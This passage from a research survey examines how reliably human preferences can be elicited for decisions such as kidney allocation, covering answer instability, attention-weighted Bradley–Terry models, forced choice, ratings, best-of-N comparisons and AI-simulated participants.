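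Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted information that the question left out. People who fill such a gap with different assumptions at different times may give different answers even if their values haven't changed.

Half of the people used cutoffs or otherwise transformed the facts about patients. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Many ignored small differences and then decided by the most important remaining fact, while a few gave each patient points.

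Someone who applies such a rule consistently will answer a repeated question the same way, even if a linear model predicts the answer badly. Repeating questions therefore helps a researcher tell whether the person is inconsistent or the model is unsuitable.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Inconsistency in a person's answers generally limits how accurately a model can predict them. If someone picks patient A in 86% of repeats of the same question, a model that always predicts A will be right 86% of the time. A model could do better only if it had information about what made the answer vary.

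If a person picks one of two options 86% of the time, two independent answers agree with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%. A good model can therefore predict the person's next answer more accurately than their previous answer does, because the model has averaged out some of the noise.

The ceiling for a whole test depends on its mix of questions. Suppose 60% of the questions are easy, with a stability of 99%, and the rest are controversial, with a stability of 86%. The ceiling is then about 94%, and a model with 83% accuracy is about 11 points below it. If every question is controversial, the ceiling is 86%, and the same model is only three points below it. Stability measured from a few repeats slightly overstates the ceiling, as the coin-tossing example shows.

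Keswani and colleagues measured how much instability reduces models' accuracy. They split people at the median on two measures, how stable their answers were and how stable the models fitted to their successive sessions were. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both. For a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points.

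For the 153 least stable people, errors also increased with the number of questions between the training session and the prediction, and the increase was clear in three of four tests. Random slips alone would produce a constant error rate, so the increase is better evidence of real change than the disagreement between session models, though tiredness could contribute.

### An even split with two meanings

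So far, an even split has meant that two options are about equally good for the person. It can also mean that one option is much better but people can't easily see why. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds this possibility to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (u(A) − u(B))

The log odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of choosing A. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, they equal the utility gap. Here u is the utility an option would have for the person once they had taken in all the relevant information, and β measures how strongly the utility gap affects the answer. Earlier sections used a single β for everyone, but Xing lets it differ from pair to pair. The term η is a tendency unrelated to merit, such as a habit of picking the option on the left.

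A gap of 0.1 with β = 1 gives log odds of 0.1, so the person picks the better option 52.5% of the time. A gap of 2 with β = 0.05 gives the same result. A difference in waiting-list deaths could likewise have a large gap but a low β if people had to work it out from several statistics on a crowded screen.

Halving β roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to find out which option is better. When β is zero, no number of answers is enough.

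### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

Uneven attention can also distort a ranking when every majority favors the better option. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Imagine that they are three transplant policies. The advantages of A are hard to see, while B is obviously better than C. With moderate values for the attention paid to each pair and no default tendency, the example works out as follows:

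| Pair | True gap | Attention, β | Choices for the better option | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total number of wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 88 = 128 and C wins 40 + 12 = 52. The fitted utilities are about 1.1 for B, 1.0 for A and 0 for C, so the model ranks the second-best policy first. Collecting more comparisons would reduce the uncertainty in these estimates but would not correct the ranking.

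These data don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, under which the log odds for A over B and for B over C should add up to those for A over C. Here the first two are 0.4 and 2.0, so A should beat C 92% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. A researcher can run this check on any three options that people have compared in all three pairs.

Counting majorities would correctly put A ahead of B in this example, but it wouldn't always work. If people also had a default tendency of −0.6 against A when comparing it with B, the log odds would fall from 0.4 to −0.2 and B would win that pair as well. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate utility, attention and default tendencies, because any utilities can fit the data with some set of default tendencies.

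### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for the same warning sign in votes from Chatbot Arena. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. The best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained (measured by weighted squares). Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and would leave 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time.

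So a single score per model nearly describes these votes, but not fully. It is much less clear whether lapses of attention are the reason. The votes combine different people and different prompts, which can produce the same pattern even when everyone pays attention. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers are hard to check, but it was absent for mathematical prompts, where answers aren't easy to check either. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06).

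Response times can supply some of the information missing from the choices. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the true gap between the options was known. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of that gap. Response times revealed more: the average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Judging angles is not a moral decision, but recording response times takes almost no extra effort.

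A more direct test would be to give half the participants a clearer display or a short explanation of the difference. If their answers move from 50:50 to 70:30, the difference was probably hidden. If the split stays even, the options are more likely to be close.

### Sides and order

A habit of picking the left-hand option works like η. With η = 0.2, an option that is always on the left is chosen over an equally good one 55:45. Randomizing which option appears on the left brings the average back to 50:50.

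Random placement doesn't fully solve the problem for someone with a strong habit of choosing the left-hand option. Suppose η is 2 and the true gap is 1. The person picks the better option 95% of the time when it is on the left and 27% when it is on the right. That averages 61%, compared with 73% without the habit, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.45. The researcher can correct this by adding a term for the left-hand side to the fitted model, ideally a separate one for each person. If 30 people give 50 independent answers each, the overall share of left-hand choices has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a moderate habit in the group.

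Boerstler and colleagues randomized the sides but didn't report how often people picked the left-hand patient, so the size of the effect can't be determined from their study. They also changed the sides and the order of the facts between repeats, so any bias from the layout counts as instability in their results. Some of the 10–14% may therefore come from the screen layout rather than the passage of time. Comparing repeats with the same layout to repeats with a changed layout would settle this.

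Where people look may also affect what they choose. In the experiment with the bars, each extra second spent looking at one item rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it. For two equal items, that raises the chance of choosing it from 50% to 71%. But people may look longer at an item because they are already inclined to choose it, so this is an upper limit on how much looking alone changes choices.

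The order of the questions matters because people learn the task and tire of it. In pilot tests for *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) found that people sped up considerably after the first three kidney questions. The researchers expected online participants to stay attentive for 20 to 30 questions. Randomizing the order for each person keeps these effects from always falling on the same questions.

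### When people have to choose

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) measured how forcing people to choose changes the results. They asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could choose to flip a coin instead, and did so in 30% of their answers.

| Group and treatment of coin flips | Share for the more popular patient |
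|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83% |
| Coin option, flips discarded | 89% |
| Coin option, each flip counted as half a vote for each patient | 77% |

Neither way of handling the coin flips gives the same result as forcing a choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the flips would have become votes for the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many undecided people evidently lean one way but don't think their preference should decide who gets a kidney.

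A forced choice can make a trivial difference look important. When one patient had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When people could flip a coin instead, most did. A system trained on the forced answers could refuse someone a transplant because of one extra drink a week.

People flip coins for different reasons, so no single correction suits everyone. In a second survey, 106 people used the coin option at least once. The model that best fit 27% of them assumes that people flip when the two patients seem nearly equal, and the model that best fit another 21% assumes that they flip when both patients seem deserving. The option's wording may also matter, because choosing a coin flip can express a view about fairness that choosing "undecided" doesn't necessarily.

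Flanigan and Si simulated how forced answers affect fitted weights. When undecided people chose in a way that didn't match the model's assumptions, the total error in the weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. For example, when they chose based on their most important attribute, its fitted weight was 13 percentage points too high.

In the simulation described earlier, discarding undecided answers left a total error of 0.34 after 100 questions, about twice the error from forced choices. The remaining answers come disproportionately from clear cases, so they provide little information about the trade-offs that people find hard.

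### Telling people what they value

Researchers can influence answers by describing a participant's values too early. Chan and colleagues tested this with statements that they assigned at random but presented as an AI system's assessment.

In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices between a patient with a longer life expectancy and one with more dependents. They then read an assessment that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents, and answered the same questions again. Their answers showed no shift toward the assessment.

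In the second experiment, 322 people were assigned to five groups, four of which read the assessment before making any choices. Some also had to say straight away whether they agreed with it:

| Assessment | Choices for longer life expectancy |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| "You value life expectancy more" | 56% |
| The same, then asked whether they agreed | 56% |
| "You value dependents more" | 40% |
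| The same, then asked whether they agreed | 49% |

The 11-point rise is large enough to matter, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.06), and the study found no reliable effect from the assessments about dependents. The published standard deviations of 10 to 13 points don't fit these results, because with about 65 people in each group, they would give an 11-point difference a p-value far below 0.06.

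The contrast between the experiments suggests that people are easier to influence before they have worked out their own rule. This is only a plausible reading, because the experiments also differed in their questions and in the wording of the assessments. It is still a good reason to finish collecting answers before showing people a fitted model, and to mark any later answers as given after feedback.

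### Remedies, and the limits of more data

Collecting more answers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove bias when the question, the screen or the fitted formula shifts every answer in the same direction.

| Problem | Remedy | Do more answers of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Repeat some questions and fit all the answers together | Yes |
| Change of mind | Repeat questions on another day and ask which answer the person stands by | No, they mix the old view with the new |
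| Preference still forming | Practice questions, more time and a chance to discuss reasons | Only once the person has settled on a view |
| Side and order habits | Random placement, plus a term for the side in the model | Yes with random placement, otherwise no |
| Forced choice | An "undecided" option that the model uses | No |
| Hidden differences | A clearer display, more time and recorded response times | No |
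| Early feedback | Collect the answers first | No |

Repeating questions is the most useful check to add, because researchers can use the repeats to estimate both the stability of answers and the ceiling on accuracy. If 30 people each answer five repeated questions, the resulting 150 pairs of answers are enough to measure a contradiction rate of 20% with a standard error of about three percentage points. Repeats within one session may miss changes that take days, so it is worth asking at least some participants to answer ten of the same questions again a week later.

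## Can ratings, spoken feedback or AI answers replace some comparisons?

People who don't have the time or energy for 50 comparisons can still tell a designer a lot about what they value. They can rate options one at a time, describe what they want in their own words, or pick the best of several options. A designer can also have an AI system interview them or predict their answers. Ratings and free descriptions can greatly reduce the number of questions. Choosing from larger sets of options mostly replaces time spent answering with time spent reading, and AI predictions can so far replace only a few of each person's answers.

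### Telling a robot what to change

In their study of people with paralysis, Shankar and colleagues tried three ways of learning how an assistive robot should behave. The ten participants watched it fetch things for a meal and gave preferences about its speed, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay. Everyone used all three methods, in varying order:

| Method | What the person did | Average time |
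|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose levels for the robot's settings in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free speech or text | Watched the task in phases and commented (73 words on average) | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise comparisons | Compared pairs of robot behaviors | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 of 153 pairs |

Free comments were less burdensome than comparisons on every scale of the NASA Task Load Index. They also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and how well people thought they had done. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher than for the questionnaire, but only because of the exhausted participant mentioned earlier. The paper plots the scores without listing them and describes the reduction in burden as significant without reporting a test. With ten participants, the results show the direction of the difference more clearly than its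 size.

A chain of language-model steps turned the comments into rules:

1. For each phase of the task, the model sorts the person's background and comments into categories that occupational therapists use, such as muscle weakness or personal values.
2. It then writes a default for each setting, with exceptions and reasons. One person's rule was to keep a medium distance, but a large one when approaching from the side, because they disliked the robot entering their personal space.
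3. It converts these rules into decision trees, made of yes/no questions that the robot's software can follow.
4. The whole process runs ten times, and a model from another company picks the version with the fewest structural faults, such as a branch that leads nowhere.

Two experts traced all 42 rules into the decision trees and found no errors. Most participants agreed that the settings suited them, but they judged only the rules made from their own comments. Shankar and colleagues did not compare those rules with the results of the other two methods, so the study is evidence that the method lowers the burden, but not that it records what people want more accurately.

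The study also put comparisons at an unfair disadvantage, because Shankar and colleagues planned to ask about every pair and dismissed adaptive methods as too demanding without testing them. At 44 seconds per comparison, a participant could answer eight or nine in the time that free comments took. By the rough count used earlier for the heart study, nine error-free answers could determine the weights of three attributes, but not preferences that change from one situation to the next. Free comments therefore probably save less time than the difference between six and 30 minutes suggests.

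The robot task also suits direct questions unusually well, because people can name the setting they want without disadvantaging anyone else. Saying that poverty matters more than distance does not specify how many minutes of driving a ten-point difference in poverty is worth. Participants in the food-donation study could write explicit weights, but this took about an hour. In the heart study, written explanations did not improve predictions. Free comments are more useful for finding what a set of comparisons leaves out, such as a missing attribute or an exception.

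### What ratings add

Fifty options form 1,225 pairs but need only 50 ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of the extra work of comparing. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, scored 50 paintings in their genre from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

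Each expert compared 612 of the 1,225 pairs of paintings. To check whether half the pairs would be enough, the researchers had an AI model judge all of them. A ranking based on 612 of the model's answers had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking based on all 1,225. This is an easy way to plan a study, but it overstates how well half the pairs would do, because the 612 answers are also half of the data behind the full ranking. An AI model's errors may also follow a different pattern from an expert's.

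| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Items judged by each expert | 50 paintings | 612 pairs |
| Total time for 15 experts | about 7 hours | about 108 hours |
| Agreement among experts (1 = identical rankings) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of one expert's ranking with the panel's | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of three experts' ranking with the panel's | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Comparisons produced more agreement, partly because experts used the rating scale so differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. But the comparisons took 15 times as long. Three experts could rate all the paintings in a combined hour and a half or so, while one expert needed about seven hours for the comparisons. The three experts' ranking was also closer to the panel's ranking from ratings than the single expert's was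 to the panel's ranking from comparisons. Because the two panel rankings come from different methods, this is only a rough guide, but it favors recruiting two more raters over asking one person for hundreds of comparisons.

Ratings can also show whether an option is good enough, which comparisons cannot. Zhao and colleagues chose up to six paintings for each genre and quality whose ratings the experts agreed on, and used them as anchors. While fitting scores to the comparisons, they pulled the anchors toward their rated levels. They then converted each painting's fitted score q to the rating scale with

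score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b)))

where the anchors determine a and b. Two different fitting methods then gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors.

A transplant committee could do something similar by asking participants to rate a few policies as acceptable or unacceptable before comparing others. But the method depends on finding policies that people rate alike. If they disagree about what is acceptable, averaging their ratings into a single anchor will hide that disagreement, so the designer should keep a separate scale for each person.

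Ratings can also narrow down a long list. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes an algorithm that starts with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the promising options, then gradually shifts to comparisons among them. It combines the two because early comparisons often waste effort on pairs of poor options, while ratings are bad at separating good ones. The algorithm chooses each question by how much it reduces the expected loss from selecting the wrong options, relative to the effort it takes. It beat the few existing methods in simulation but has not yet been tested with people.

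A comparison can be quicker than a rating. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, a 2021 study of computer-generated gestures, participants spent about six seconds less per page when comparing than when rating. When ratings save time, it is mainly because fewer are needed.

### Choosing the best of several options

When a volunteer picks charity A from A, B and C, one answer shows that A beats both of the others. The Bradley–Terry formula extends naturally to such choices:

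P(choosing option i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ)

where the sum runs over every option on the screen. With the first section's utilities of 2.3, 1.3 and 1.4, the volunteer picks A 56% of the time, B 21% and C 23%. A choice among N options can provide at most log₂ N bits of information, so the limit rises from one bit for a pair to two for a set of four.

Each extra option also takes time to read. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed 83 people who picked the most positive word from a list and then labeled it positive or negative. They took about 4.0 seconds plus 0.63 seconds per word. Most of the time was therefore a fixed cost, which longer lists spread over more options. For charity profiles, reading may account for nearly all the time. The table compares the two cases, assuming 40 seconds per charity:

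| Options | Words: time | Words: most bits per minute | Charities: time | Charities: most bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 s | 11 | 80 s | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5.9 s | 16 | 120 s | 0.79 |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 18 | 160 s | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10.3 s | 19 | 400 s | 0.50 |

In theory, a choice among three charities is at most 6% more efficient than a choice between two, and a choice among ten is at least a third less efficient. Noise makes large sets look even worse. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues accounted for it, lists of three words gave the most information per second. In simulated learning, error fell more slowly over time with choices from ten words than with choices from three.

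Ranking the whole set provides more information per question, but each question takes much longer to answer. To learn to classify words with 75% accuracy, the simulation needed 1,310 labels of single words (about 95 minutes at the measured speeds), 468 choices from four words (about 51 minutes) or 191 rankings of four words (about 55 minutes). Ranking took 85% fewer questions than labelling single words but only 42% less time, and it was slightly slower than choosing.

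To create training data, developers of language models generate N responses, select the best and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens the gap between winner and loser, which makes the order easier to learn, but also concentrates the data on the best responses and leaves few comparisons among middling ones. They recommend a large N when there are few comparisons to learn from and a small N when there are many.

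In one experiment, 2,048 choices of the best of 16 responses trained a reward model as well as 8,192 ordinary pairs did. Another reward model made those choices. People would have given a quarter as many answers but read twice as many responses, 32,768 instead of 16,384. A simple tournament takes 15 comparisons to find the best of 16 responses, rather than the four (log₂ N) that Pukdee and colleagues suggest, which is the number of rounds. Someone who has to find each winner by comparing pairs would therefore make about 30,700 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the ordinary method needs.

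Sets of three or four options are worth trying when each option is a short phrase or a picture that people can take in at a glance. Pairs are safer when the options are patients, policies or videos.

### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer removes the need for staff to conduct sessions, but it doesn't shorten them for participants. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues describe one they built, which speaks aloud and improvises follow-up questions. It interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. At the $40 an hour assumed in the earlier budget, human interviewers would have cost about $84,000 for the conversations alone. In a pilot, the AI's transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers as transcripts from trained interviewers.

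Two hours is still a lot to ask, since a participant could answer 120 one-minute comparisons in that time. For a single decision, a shorter interview about the reasons behind a few comparisons would be more useful than asking for a life story.

### How well AI predicts a person's answers

Park and colleagues used the interviews to simulate each participant with a language model, then tested the simulations on survey questions about politics, religion, family and other subjects. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later:

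| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches with the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were barely more useful than giving everyone the most popular answer. The interviews were much more useful, and using only a random fifth of each transcript still gave 67.1%. The transcripts explicitly contained the answer to about one question in ten, and grounds for inferring it for about four in ten.

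Results for decisions with trade-offs are less encouraging. Participants also played five games in which they divided real money or chose whether to cooperate. None of the simulations predicted their choices better than simply guessing the average choice, even when they used the interviews. Allocating scarce food or organs resembles these games at least as much as it resembles an opinion survey.

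*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested simulations built from each person's answers to about 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, these "digital twins" scored 75% for accuracy, a figure similar to that of Park and colleagues, but the measure gives partial credit for near misses, and random answers scored 63%. Simulations based on demographic facts alone did about as well as the twins. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own was only about 0.2.

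*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between AI twins' answers and those of 500 people in a long-running German survey. Its accuracy figure of 79% also includes partial credit for wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, for example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%.

A general-purpose model with no information about the participants is a poor substitute for them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared AI models with 289 people who judged every pair of eight patient profiles. The models mostly agreed with the majority when the patients differed on one attribute, but diverged from people when several attributes conflicted, and those conflicts are the reason for eliciting comparisons.

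### Whose views disappear

A simulation can be accurate on average and still get a minority's preferences wrong. If 90% of people prefer policy A, predicting A for everyone is right 90% of the time but wrong for every person who prefers B. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes the same problem with personality tests. Many models had a low average error while their predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population, so researchers need to check accuracy separately for people with unusually high or low trait scores.

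Results by group depend heavily on how researchers build the simulation. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps when they used interviews and surveys. These are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups:

| Grouping | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | People's own retest |
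|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Religious attendance was the exception, where the gap grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. For the groupings in the table, the remaining gaps are no larger than the differences in how consistently people answer. This is good evidence that richer information makes simulations fairer to broad groups, but the simulations can still miss people with unusual views within each group.

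Simulated answers tend to vary less than real ones, so they can underrepresent unusual views. Peng and colleagues' twins varied less than people did on 154 of 164 outcomes. In the study by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of simulated answers was 70% of the real one when the simulations were based on demographic facts and 87% when they were based on interviews and surveys. If views follow a normal distribution, about 4.6% of people hold views more than two standard deviations from the average. The share of simulated answers that far from the average would be 2.1% at 87% of the real spread, which is less than half the real share, and 0.4% at 70%.

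Simulated answers also follow political ideology more closely than people's real answers do. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among people and 0.38 in the best of these simulations. A designer who relied on simulated answers could conclude that stakeholders fall into two political camps when many hold a mixture of views.

### How many answers a prediction is worth

A researcher can use predictions as a starting point and correct them with people's real answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a study by Wang and colleagues that combined simulated and real product choices in this way, which reduced the data needed for market research by 25% to 80%. The study's aim was to estimate the preferences of a group.

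The saving is much smaller for a model of one person. Without a prediction, the researcher's best first guess at someone's weight is the group average. A prediction that has a correlation of r with people's true weights improves on that guess by as much as

(s / v)² × r² / (1 − r²)

extra answers would, where s (the error from one answer) and v (the spread between people) are 0.32 and 0.16, as before. A correlation of 0.2 is then worth about a sixth of one answer, and a correlation of 0.59 is worth about two. Park and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 for survey questions with ordered answers, after correcting for inconsistency, which would be worth about five. All this assumes that AI models predict trade-offs as well as they predict opinions, which the money games give reason to doubt. In a session of 40 comparisons, the prediction might therefore save two to five questions, and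 a two-hour interview would be an absurd price for that. It makes sense only if the designer will reuse the interview for many decisions, or already has similar information.

### Where the effort goes

| Substitute | Questions for each participant | Effort that replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Far fewer for a long list | More raters, to average out different uses of the scale |
| Free comments | Far fewer | Turning comments into rules and checking them |
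| Best of several options | Fewer | More reading for the participant |
| AI interviewer | No fewer | None for the participant, but much less staff time |
| AI predictions | Slightly fewer for one person, perhaps far fewer for a group average | Collecting background information and testing predictions for each group |

Ratings are the easiest alternative to recommend because they reduce the total work as well as the number of questions. Free-form comments are the next easiest when people can name what they want. Testing AI predictions properly takes much of the effort they save. As with fatigue, detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy takes about 250 real answers from each group, or ten answers from each of 25 people. If a group is too small to provide that many, nobody can verify AI predictions for it, so its members should answer for themselves.
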